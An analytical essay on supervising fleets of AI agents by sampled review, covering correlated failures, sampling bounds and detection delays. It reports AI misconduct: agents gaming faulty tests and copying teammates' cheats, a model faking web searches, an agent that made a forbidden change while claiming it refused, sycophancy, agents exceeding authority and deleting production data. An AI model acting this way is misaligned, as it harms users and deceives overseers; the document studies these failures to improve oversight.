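How often all the models failed together depended heavily on the format of the questions. When 52 models answered 130 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, there was no question that all of them missed. With the options removed, every model tested missed the same 10 of 79 questions (12.7%). In a large group, some model will usually guess the right option, and open-ended questions remove that possibility. Most work that companies give to agents is open-ended, so the higher figure is probably the better guide. Chen found a similar rate of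 7.9% on difficult programming problems, though that was only five of 63 problems, tested on 18 models.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a cited range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The gap may be much smaller than it appears, partly because the human range comes from a different study. The error measure also raises the correlation, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors, however they arrived at that number.

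Copies of one model share everything that different models share, plus their weights, so on the same question they should fail together at least as often as different models of similar ability. Chen reports that repeated answers from a single model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between different models of about the same accuracy.

Using any of these figures as a fleet's $\rho$ would be a mistake, though. The models answered test questions with one correct answer, while an agent takes many steps and sometimes notices and corrects an error. Getting a mathematics problem wrong is also different from breaking a rule that the agent could have followed. And a problem that every model misses may have an error in its answer key.

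### The dispute over measuring monoculture

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that much of the apparent excess agreement depends on the researcher's choices. Their objection comes from within the field, since Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper on monoculture and Garg co-wrote the leaderboard study.

Their main point is that whether shared errors look like monoculture depends on the baseline. Suppose two models answer equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and each gets 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones wrong. Among questions of the same difficulty, their errors are independent. Each model is wrong 30% of the time, so a baseline that uses only their overall accuracy predicts that both will be wrong on 9% of questions. Both are actually wrong on 13%, the average of 1% and 25%. A researcher could call the extra 4 percentage points monoculture,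 but a baseline that also accounts for difficulty predicts the full 13%.

When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline for the same two leaderboards, most of the excess correlation shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

That doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the researchers had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the study has the same blind spot, the affected questions just look hard. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models from Helm, the excess correlation almost disappeared, and it returned as they added other companies' models. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. For Helm, they conclude that nobody can yet tell which explanation is right. On HuggingFace, models grouped by developer and model family in a way that subject specialisms didn't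 explain, so the researchers accept that some monoculture exists there.

Despite this objection, the raw rate of joint failure is still useful to someone supervising a fleet, because it needs no baseline. If every copy of a model mishandles the same kind of refund, customers lose money whether the refund was hard for all AI systems or only for this one. The repeated-run results also still describe how often copies failed together on those tasks.

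But the objection does show that a value of $\rho$ measured on one set of tasks can't be assumed to hold for another. In the example above, $\rho$ is 0.19 over all the questions and zero among the hard ones, even though the models are the same. A company would have to measure the correlation on its own agents' work.

The baseline also matters to a company deciding whether to add a second model. Adding DeepSeek would have helped with the Asynq task that Opus failed, but not with a compiler task in the same benchmark, where all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%.

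### Shared instructions and updates

In April 2025 a single update changed the behaviour of a widely used AI system for all its users within two days. OpenAI describes the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began releasing the new version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. This version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

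OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, so a larger trial with the same measures would probably have produced equally good results.

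OpenAI corrected the fault as uniformly as it had introduced it. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. GPT-4o was a chatbot here, not a fleet of agents, and the update made it more sycophantic without making every reply sycophantic. But a company that updates the model behind its agents changes all of them in the same way.

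Even one sentence in a shared instruction can matter. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could pass that test only by writing code specially to satisfy it, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the faulty test.

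When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did. The sentence was true and looks harmless, and a company could easily put something like it in a template for thousands of agents.

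Shared computing infrastructure seems to matter less, at least on ordinary days. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) used METR's data to check whether runs that started at about the same time had more similar results than runs of the same task at other times. Across all models, the extra correlation was −0.04 in METR's newer dataset and 0.01 in the older one, with upper limits of 0.09 and 0.12. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the test would usually have missed a small one.

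### Faults that spread between agents

The rest of Vaid's work, 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, concerns cheating that agents pick up from each other. In the basic design, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. When the record contained a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

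Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record copied it, usually despite a "rejected" label. Vaid suggests two explanations for the copying. An "accepted" label may work as permission, and the code itself shows agents how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. The second would explain why agents copied even rejected cheats.

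Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one agent's cheating would spread. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the second round to 30% in the fifth. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

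The gap between 44% and 2% may partly reflect other differences, because only the agents next to the planted cheater were randomly assigned a cheating neighbour. The team experiments are stronger evidence because Vaid controlled what each agent saw. The effect is far larger than any in the broker data, where new colleagues with a history of misconduct made a broker 37% more likely to offend. But Vaid's agents all faced the same faulty test, and brokers rarely have such a direct opportunity to copy.

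Cheating did not always spread. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem in the networks. Within a single conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents that had not. The difference mostly disappeared, to 39% against 32%, when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. Warnings also reduced cheating. When honest agents in the network posted messages about the faulty test, cheating reached 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. Vaid acknowledges that most of the experiments began with a planted cheat and that all of them used programming problems with one faulty test. The experiments don't show how often cheating would start by itself in a working fleet.

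Models varied widely in how readily they copied cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Adding one accepted cheat to GPT-4.1's record raised its cheating rate from 9% to 86%. The ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Opus model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. In a fleet that runs on one model, though, all the agents are likely to be about equally susceptible. The fleet may therefore contain no agent that would refuse to copy another's cheat, whereas a human office usually has a few people who would refuse.

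## When does shared failure mislead a random sample, and when does it help?

A random sample of actions that agents have already taken gives an unbiased estimate of their fault rate, however strongly the faults are correlated. Correlation can help, because one sampled case may expose a fault that every agent shares. But it can also lead reviewers to overestimate how much a large sample from a few agents tells them. And it can mislead a company that uses a clean sample to predict next month's faults, to judge how many agents might fail at once, or to clear situations that the sample never included.

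### Faults that have already happened

The derivation for brokers added up variances on the assumption that faults were independent. A team that picks actions at random doesn't need faults to be independent, because the random selection makes the draws independent. Suppose an archive holds $N$ actions, and let $y_i$ be the score of action $i$, 1 or 0 as before. Whatever caused the faults, these scores no longer change. If the team draws $n$ actions at random, each action has a chance of $n/N$ of selection, so the expected number of faults in the sample is

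$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{n}{N}\,y_i = np$$

where $p$ is the share of faulty actions in the archive. Dividing by $n$ gives $p$, so the sampled rate is right on average. The correlation between agents appears nowhere in this calculation, and it doesn't appear in the standard error either.

Statisticians call this design-based inference. *Bayesian Analysis of Finite Populations under Simple Random Sampling* traces it to a 1934 paper by Neyman and notes that it requires no assumption about how the values are distributed. For animal health surveys, *Design-Based Approach for Analysing Survey Data in Veterinary Research* treats an animal's test result as fixed and only the choice of animals as random.

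People who work with correlated data often doubt this. In *Design-based, model-based, and model-assisted approach for sampling and inference*, Brus tests the doubt with a simulated field in which nearby points have similar values. Brus drew two points at random from the field 1,000 times and found no correlation between their values. When Brus instead fixed two points ten metres apart and simulated 1,000 fields, the values were correlated. A month's archive is like the single field because it already exists and only the selection is random.

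Suppose that, in the earlier fleet with a million sessions in a month, all 20,000 faulty ones came from one bad instruction that was live for a single afternoon. A random sample of 1,000 sessions from that month would still contain about 20 faulty ones, and the firm's estimate for the month would be just as good.

This guarantee depends on a complete archive. If a shared fault also crashes sessions before the software saves their records, no sample can include those sessions. The guarantee also depends on reviewers recognising the fault. Correlation matters here because if one shared fault accounts for most cases and looks normal in the record, reviewers may miss nearly all of them.

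### How one case can expose a shared fault

A reviewer who finds one agent misreading a date can search every agent's sessions for similar dates. That search can turn up thousands more cases, and a single correction may fix them all.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1, for example, had a fault called calculator hacking, in which it sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI could have found this fault before releasing the model. They take a uniform random sample of points in real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and have the new model write the next reply at each point. An automated audit then searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

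Williams and colleagues report that, in hindsight, this audit would have surfaced calculator hacking, but they call this limited evidence because it concerns one relatively common behaviour. Still, once they had a description of the fault, they could write instructions for an AI grader and measure the fault in later models. The rate rose from 11.0 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 to 35.2 in GPT-5.4, even though the fault had a name and a test.

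A human reviewer with an ordinary sample would probably have missed it. Someone who read 1,000 random replies would have had about a 30% chance of seeing even one case at GPT-5.4's rate, and about a 10% chance at GPT-5.2's. OpenAI's samples ran to hundreds of thousands of conversations, which only software could read.

### Many actions from a few agents

Reviewers often find it easier to read 25 actions by one agent than one action by each of 25 agents, because they have to learn the background only once. Suppose they pick 40 agents at random and read 25 actions from each. If the correlation between actions by the same agent is 0.1, the design effect is $1+24\times0.1=3.4$, so the 1,000 reviews give about as much information as 294 independent ones. If 1% of the actions are faulty, the margin of error is about 1.1 percentage points instead of 0.6.

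This loss doesn't contradict Brus's argument. The reviewers made only 40 random choices, and everything else they read followed from those choices.

Reading more from the same agents helps less and less. With $m$ actions from each of $k$ agents, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

which approaches $k/\rho$ as $m$ grows. For 40 agents, it works out as follows.

| Actions read from each agent | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
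|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (1,000 in total) | 676 | 294 | 77 |
| 250 (10,000 in total) | 1,672 | 386 | 80 |
| No limit | 2,000 | 400 | 80 |

The last column may be realistic when each agent repeats one kind of task, since repeated runs of the same task had correlations of about 0.3 to 0.8. At a correlation of 0.5, reading ten times as many actions adds as much information as reading three more independent ones.

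*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) derives the same limit for an AI system's repeated attempts to continue from one starting point. With a correlation of 0.2, 500 attempts are worth about five independent ones. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the limit to agents acting as auditors and finds that at a correlation of 0.5, agents on one model provide the equivalent of at most two independent opinions, however many agents there are.

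If all 1,000 actions are clean, dividing 3 by the effective sample size of 294 gives a rough upper bound of 1% on the fault rate. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in a formula for independent trials is only an approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the fault rate varies between groups. With a correlation of 0.1, that model gives a bound of about 0.6%, twice the 0.3% for independent actions.

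Reading one action from each of 1,000 agents mostly removes this problem, as it did for brokers. It can't remove a correlation across the whole fleet, which matters when the company wants to predict what its agents will do next.

### Predicting the future from clean days

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen actions a day for 100 days and find no faults. By the rule of three, they can conclude from these 100,000 clean actions that the fault rate over those 100 days was below 0.003%. If they use that figure to predict the fault rate on later days, it could be too low by a factor of 1,000.

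If faults occur only on rare days when something shared, such as a bad update, makes every agent fail, then all 1,000 reviews on any one day will give the same result, and one would have been enough. The company has therefore seen 100 independent days, not 100,000 independent actions, and can conclude from the rule of three only that fewer than about 3% of days are bad. If 3% of days are bad, 3% of all actions will be faulty in the long run. A fleet that averages one bad day in 100 would get through 100 days without one more than a third of the time.

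Brus's distinction explains why the same data support such different bounds. The average over the archive describes a fixed set of past actions, whereas the long-run rate describes the process that produced them and will also produce next month's. Brus accepts that an effective sample size is correct for estimating the long-run rate, but not for estimating the average of a randomly sampled population.

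Reading more actions each day hardly helps. With 10,000 a day, the apparent bound falls to 0.0003%, but the company has still observed only 100 days. To show that fewer than 0.1% of days are bad, it would need about 3,000 clean days, which is more than eight years. It would surely replace the model several times before then.

A bad day may affect only some actions. If it spoils 10% of them, 1,000 reviews will almost certainly include at least one spoiled action, and the bound on bad days stays at about 3%. If it spoils 0.1%, the reviewers have a 63% chance of noticing on any bad day, and the bound rises to nearly 5%.

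Most fleets probably fall between two extremes, one where actions fail independently and one where all of a day's actions fail together. Under the beta-binomial model, a correlation of 0.01 between actions on the same day raises the bound after 100 clean days from 0.003% to about 0.013%, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 0.07%. Before quoting any of these bounds, a company needs to know how much its fault rate varies from day to day, which it can't learn from 100 clean days.

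Williams and colleagues tracked ChatGPT's misbehaviour rates by week and found that the median variation within one model's release was larger than the median change from one release to the next. OpenAI changed the system prompt and made other adjustments during these periods, so the models' own behaviour may have been steadier than the measured rates. But a company predicting its fleet's faults has to allow for such adjustments, because it will make them too.

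Forecasts from large samples can still be useful. Across 60 comparisons, the rates Williams and colleagues predicted had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, though, their forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would be the same as for GPT-5.2.

Their worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which they predicted would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, about one-twentieth of the actual 35.2. The main cause seems to have been a mismatch between the simulation and the real service. They estimate that without this mismatch, their largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. A larger sample from the same simulation would have made the forecast more precise but would not have corrected the error caused by the mismatch.

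### How many agents can fail at once

A company may be able to repair ten wrong payments in an hour but not a thousand, so it also needs to know how many agents could fail together. Suppose 10,000 agents each take one action in the same minute, and each action has a 0.1% chance of a fault. The average number of faults is 10. If they are independent, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{10{,}000\times0.001\times0.999}\approx3.2$$

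and more than 20 faults in a minute would be rare.

If the correlation between agents is 0.01, the design effect for a group of 10,000 is about 101, and the standard deviation is multiplied by the square root of that, which brings it to about 32. The average is still 10, so a month's random sample would give about the same fault rate with or without this correlation. With a correlation of 0.03, as in the earlier example of a fleet with mixed tasks, the standard deviation would be about 55.

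A count with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 32 must be very uneven, because it can't fall below zero. If the fault rate varies from minute to minute according to a beta distribution, about 63% of minutes have no faults and about 2% have more than 100. If faults were independent, only about one minute in 22,000 would have none. So the correlated fleet looks better most of the time, and a manager who checked it for a few minutes would probably be reassured.

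Knowing the exact fault rate and correlation is not enough to work out the worst case. The same two numbers fit a fleet in which about 10 agents fail in a normal minute and all 10,000 fail in one minute out of 100,000, or roughly once every ten weeks. Chen found this problem in groups of different models, where correlations between pairs underestimated how often all the models failed together.

Measurements of pairs show how wrong it can be to assume that agents fail independently. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave 18,000 tasks to pairs of agents in which the first handed its work to the second. When both agents ran on the same small Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where either did. If each agent failed on 5% of tasks, independence would imply that both failed on 0.25% of them. With a 90% overlap, both would fail on about 4.7%.

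Some of this overlap may come from the handoff, since an agent that receives bad work is more likely to fail. But the link weakened significantly when the researchers gave the second agent a different model, so the shared model seems to account for part of the overlap. Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove that more data can leave a company worse off if it estimates joint failures with the wrong statistical model, because its margin of error keeps shrinking around an incorrect answer.

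The timing of faults in a random sample can be a useful clue to shared failure. If reviewers find 20 faults in a month's sample and 18 occurred on the same afternoon, the faults are clearly not independent. A sample with no faults, or only two or three, doesn't provide this clue.

### Situations that the sample never included

Suppose a fault appears only under a condition that arises in one of every 100,000 tasks, such as an invoice with two currencies. A random sample of 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of including that condition. Taking the tasks from 1,000 different agents doesn't improve the odds, because using more copies of the model doesn't make the condition more common among the sampled tasks.

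The estimated fault rate will still be close to correct. Even if every agent fails whenever the condition arises, that adds only 0.001 percentage points to the rate, or ten faults in a million tasks. The condition matters more if each of those ten faults does serious damage, or if it suddenly becomes common. For example, if a large supplier starts sending invoices in two currencies, a fault that was too rare to appear in the sample could affect much of the fleet's work by the next morning.

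*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) measured how sharply failures can rise when a condition appears. It compared runs in ordinary simulated settings with runs in matching settings that contained a hazard. Averaged over 16 models, the share of runs in which the agent exceeded its authority rose from 0% to 43.1% when the setting contained a hazard of that type. The share in which it mishandled software errors rose from 0% to 49.7%.

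Runs without software errors will naturally show no mishandled errors. Likewise, if a company's sample happens to contain no software errors, its clean record is no evidence of how the agents would handle one. Testing hazards one at a time would not have been enough either, because 18.9% of the failures in runs with several hazards did not occur in any of the matching runs with a single hazard.

Kaur points out that a clean red-team result on one set of inputs puts no upper limit on the fault rate for another set, unless there is reason to think the two are alike. Kaur compared the prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries. A random sample of a fleet's own work avoids this mismatch for past tasks, but to apply the result to future tasks,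 the company has to assume that the work won't change much.

### Which fault rates a clean result can rule out

Even when trials are independent and the work doesn't change, some faults are too rare for a clean sample to provide much evidence about them. To find this limit, Kaur calculates the most that one result can shift the odds between two hypotheses, given a fixed testing budget. Kaur calls this maximum the evidential ceiling.

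Suppose someone wants to know whether a fault rate is $p$ or only half of $p$. A clean result in $n$ trials is less likely under the higher rate, by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n\approx e^{-np/2}$$

The new odds of the higher rate are the original odds multiplied by this factor. To halve the odds, $np/2$ must equal $\ln 2$, so $n$ must be about $1.4/p$. Kaur assumes that a tester could feasibly run at most 100,000 trials. With that many trials, a clean result can halve the odds only if $p$ is at least about 1.4 in 100,000.

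Kaur's figures for the number of clean trials rise steeply for rarer faults.

| Evidence required | Rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a company starts with even odds and thinks deploying an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, it should use the bottom row. A sample of 1,000 would then be enough for a fault rate of 1% but far too small for 0.1%.

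Kaur still treats clean results as evidence. With 520 trials and a suspected failure rate of 1%, about five failures would be expected, so a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. Below a rate of about 0.13%, a single failure becomes the stronger evidence. This favours sampling for common faults and careful investigation of individual cases for rare ones.

Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, show how to report a clean result without claiming too much. They asked 96 fresh agents to match an earlier agent's result without the experimental data that agent had used. None succeeded, which puts each run's chance of success below 4.68% at 99% confidence, if the runs are independent and conditions stay the same. They add that if the true chance were 1%, 96 runs would have had only about a 62% chance of producing at least one success.

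The limit of 1.4 in 100,000 falls if testers can run more trials. OpenAI's sample for GPT-5.4 had about 700,000 conversations, seven times Kaur's assumed maximum, because AI graders read them. By Kaur's formula, finding no failures in a sample that size could halve the odds for a failure rate of about 2 in a million.

Williams and colleagues used a stricter standard. They assumed their audit would detect any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, and calculated that it would very probably catch any kind more common than 2.86 per 100,000. They accept that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would be unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* says that the reliability required of the most critical software is often near or beyond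 the limit of the state of the art.

These numbers are optimistic for a fleet because they assume independent trials. The 100 clean days described earlier contain 100,000 reviews, which is Kaur's maximum. But if whole days succeed or fail together, the company has only 100 trials, and it can't halve the odds for any kind of bad day that occurs on fewer than about 1.4% of days.

Kaur's limit also applies to tests that wait for a fault to turn up, but a test that deliberately provokes the fault can be far more informative. Kaur gives an invented example of a campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a fault rate of 0.1%. Getting that much information from one campaign depends on knowing roughly what to look for.

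### When correlation makes oversight easier

There is a good argument that a company should prefer some faults to be correlated. A supervisor of brokers may have to find hundreds of separate problems, whereas a fleet of agents may have only a few, each repeated many times. A simple calculation shows which faults this argument applies to.

Suppose the faults in a fleet have several causes, and cause $j$ affects a share $p_j$ of sessions. Assume that a reviewer who sees one fault can identify its cause and find every other case. Then a random sample of $n$ sessions exposes cause $j$ with probability $1-(1-p_j)^n$, and the expected share of all faults that it exposes is

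$$\frac{\sum_j p_j\left[1-(1-p_j)^n\right]}{\sum_j p_j}$$

If a million sessions contain 2,000 faults, a random sample of 1,000 sessions will contain two faults on average, whether or not the faults share causes. If all the faults have one cause, reviewers who read the sample have an 86% chance of exposing all of them. If there are 20 causes with 100 faults each, they can expect to expose about 10% of the faults. If every fault has its own cause, they can expect to expose 0.1%, the sampling fraction. Correlation therefore lets reviewers learn much more from the faults they find.

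The advantage depends on how common each cause is. If a cause accounted for only 10 of the million sessions, the sample would have about a 1% chance of finding it, whether or not it was shared. Calculator hacking therefore supports the reply only in part. It was a shared fault with a recognisable pattern, but in later models it was rare enough that a sample of 1,000 would probably have missed it.

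The calculation also assumes that finding one case leads to all the rest, which is easiest when the fault happens every time. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested nine models on 20 simulated office tasks in 2,128 runs. Software compared the database before and after each run to detect changes the agent should not have made. Some tasks led to damage repeatedly, but no task did so on every run of any model.

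In one task, the agent had to wait for a board's approval before making an irreversible change. Claude Opus 4.6 went ahead without approval in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single test would miss the problem 84% of the time, and a tester would need about 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Khurdi estimates the correlation between damaging runs at 0.12 to 0.31 in most of the data and detected none in one subset. These values are lower than most of the correlations for ordinary task failures.

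A reviewer who finds one unapproved change can't assume that every similar session contains one, and a single clean rerun doesn't show that the task is free of the problem. The company can still use the first case to decide which sessions to check, which is far better than starting from a random sample again. But a person or a program has to check each of those sessions.

Reviewers also have to recognise that first case. One of Khurdi's models made the forbidden change but wrote that it had refused, so a reviewer who read only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal. If a whole fleet did the same, the reviewer could read thousands of transcripts and record every one as safe. Checking the database would expose the fault in the first one.

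Correlation therefore helps reviewers find faults that are common, follow a recognisable pattern, and leave evidence that reviewers examine, such as a wrong tax rate in every invoice. It helps little with faults that have rare triggers or with sudden failures that haven't happened yet. Even with the wrong tax rate, the benefit of finding it depends on how many invoices the agents have sent by the time someone reads the sample.

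## How much can agents do before a sampled review catches a fault?

A fleet of fast agents can commit tens of thousands of faults before a sampled review stops them. Most of these happen after the first faulty action is sampled but before someone reads it and responds. Responding sooner therefore usually helps much more than reading a larger sample. Even a prompt review comes too late for actions that nobody can undo.

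### Faults before and after the first sampled one

Suppose a firm selects each action for review at random with probability $f$, the sampling fraction. The chance that the first $k$ faults all escape selection is $(1-f)^k$. Adding up these chances for every $k$ from zero gives the average number of faults up to and including the first one in the sample:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-f)^k=\frac{1}{f}$$

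With a sampling fraction $f$ of 1%, the first fault to be sampled is, on average, the 100th. Half the time it is among the first 69, but about one time in 20, nearly 300 faults go by before it. If reviewers recognise only a share $s$ of the faults they read, the average number of faults before they recognise one rises to $1/(fs)$.

Selecting a faulty action doesn't stop anything. Someone still has to read the record, work out what went wrong and halt or correct the agents. Call the time this takes the review delay, $d$. If the fleet takes $r$ actions an hour and a share $p$ of them are faulty, the agents commit another $rpd$ faults during the delay. The average total is

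$$\frac{1}{f}+rpd$$

The detection lag is the time from the first fault until someone acts on it, so it includes the wait for a fault to enter the sample and the review delay.

If a branch of 20 brokers sends 1,000 messages and orders a day and 1% are faulty, it commits 10 faults a day. With a review delay of 30 days, 300 more faults occur before reviewers respond. If an agent fleet takes 100,000 actions an hour and 1% are faulty, it commits 1,000 faults an hour. With a review delay of 24 hours, 24,000 more occur. The fleet's reviewers respond 30 times as fast, but 80 times as many faults occur before they do.

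| Sampling fraction | Faults up to the first sampled one | Time this takes in the branch | Branch total | Time this takes in the fleet | Fleet total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 days | 1,300 | 1 hour | 25,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 days | 400 | 6 minutes | 24,100 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 day | 310 | 36 seconds | 24,010 |

These totals assume that one response stops every fault, which is more plausible for a fleet with one bad instruction than for 20 separate brokers.

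### Why a larger sample doesn't shorten the delay

Raising the sampling fraction from 0.1% to 10% cuts the branch's total by about three-quarters but the fleet's by only 4%. The sampling fraction appears only in the first term of the formula. The review delay depends on how often the firm collects records, how long they wait in a queue, and how quickly a reviewer can reach someone authorized to stop the agents. A larger sample may even lengthen the queue if the same reviewers must read it.

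The two terms are equal when $f = 1/(rpd)$, which is 1 in 300 for the branch and 1 in 24,000 for the fleet. In both cases, the firm reads 100 actions per review delay, the average number needed to find one fault at a fault rate of 1%. At higher sampling rates, most of the faults come from the delay. To reduce the fleet's second term to the branch's 300 faults, the firm would have to respond within 18 minutes.

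For rare faults, the sampling fraction matters more than the review delay. If only one action in 100,000 is faulty, the same fleet commits one fault an hour. With a sampling fraction of 0.1%, an average of 1,000 faults occur over nearly six weeks before one enters the sample, and the 24-hour delay adds only 24. A tenfold larger sample would cut the total from 1,024 to 124.

A shared failure can greatly increase the number of faults that follow the first sampled one, without changing the average number that come before it. If a bad update made 10% of the fleet's actions faulty, 240,000 more faults would occur during a 24-hour delay. Releasing an update to a few agents first would reduce this number, because fewer actions would be at risk.

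### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Securities regulators faced this problem with automated trading long before AI agents. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a broker-dealer that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading on August 1, 2012.

Knight used an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In the days before, a technician had copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 and that no longer detected when an order was filled. When the market opened, the server kept sending orders on behalf of customers who already had all the shares they wanted. The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million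 trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second.

A random sample of 0.1% of these trades would have included one within the first second, on average. But Knight's senior staff noticed the problem without a sample, because they saw a large volume of positions building up in an internal account when the market opened. They couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from, and Knight had no supervisory procedures for such an incident, so its technology team tried to repair the router while the router kept trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, and those servers began to make the same error.

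From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent 97 automated emails identifying an error in the router. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight's main risk monitor also depended entirely on people. It showed positions only after trades had happened, raised no automatic alerts, and fell behind when volume was high.

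Almost all of the harm therefore came from the time it took to stop the router. Knight's staff saw the positions early, which a sampled review could not have guaranteed, but the firm still lost about $10 million for every minute of trading.

### Checks before an order reaches the market

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of failure, Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. The codified version, *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker-dealer with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to reject certain orders before they enter the market. These include orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, orders outside reasonable limits on price or size, and apparent duplicates. The firm may check price and size order by order or over a short period.

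Several of Knight's systems checked orders before they reached the router, but none adequately checked the orders that came out of it. The SEC suggested that one suitable control would have been a simple comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. It also found that Knight had no automatic way to stop orders when the firm as a whole exceeded its capital limits. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule.

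The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) says the checks have to be automatic because errors in automated processes "can rapidly compound" at high speeds. A firm may use manual checks only for an order that people handle by hand from start to finish, such as one that a floor broker takes by telephone, writes on a paper ticket and trades in person. If any electronic system helps execute the trade, the firm must use automated checks before the order enters the market.

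This is a sensible way to decide where sampling is enough. The staff's distinction depends on how the order is sent, so even a careful and experienced trader gets no exemption for an electronic order. An AI agent that sent orders to an exchange through a broker-dealer's systems would presumably need the same checks. But the rule covers only orders for securities, and most agents do other things, such as sending messages, paying suppliers and changing files.

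### Deletions and the time to undo them

Even a single agent can do a lot of damage before anyone looks. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A 1% sample would have included a deletion within the first quarter of a second, on average, but a reviewer who opened it two minutes later would have found the agent already finished.

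In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes reservation and payment management software for car rental companies. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent removed the database and its attached backups with a single request. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

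The formula for a stream of faults doesn't apply here, because there was only one faulty action. A random sample of 1% of the agent's actions would have had a 1% chance of including it. Even a reviewer who read every action would have been too late unless they could respond within nine seconds, and the outage soon made the problem obvious anyway.

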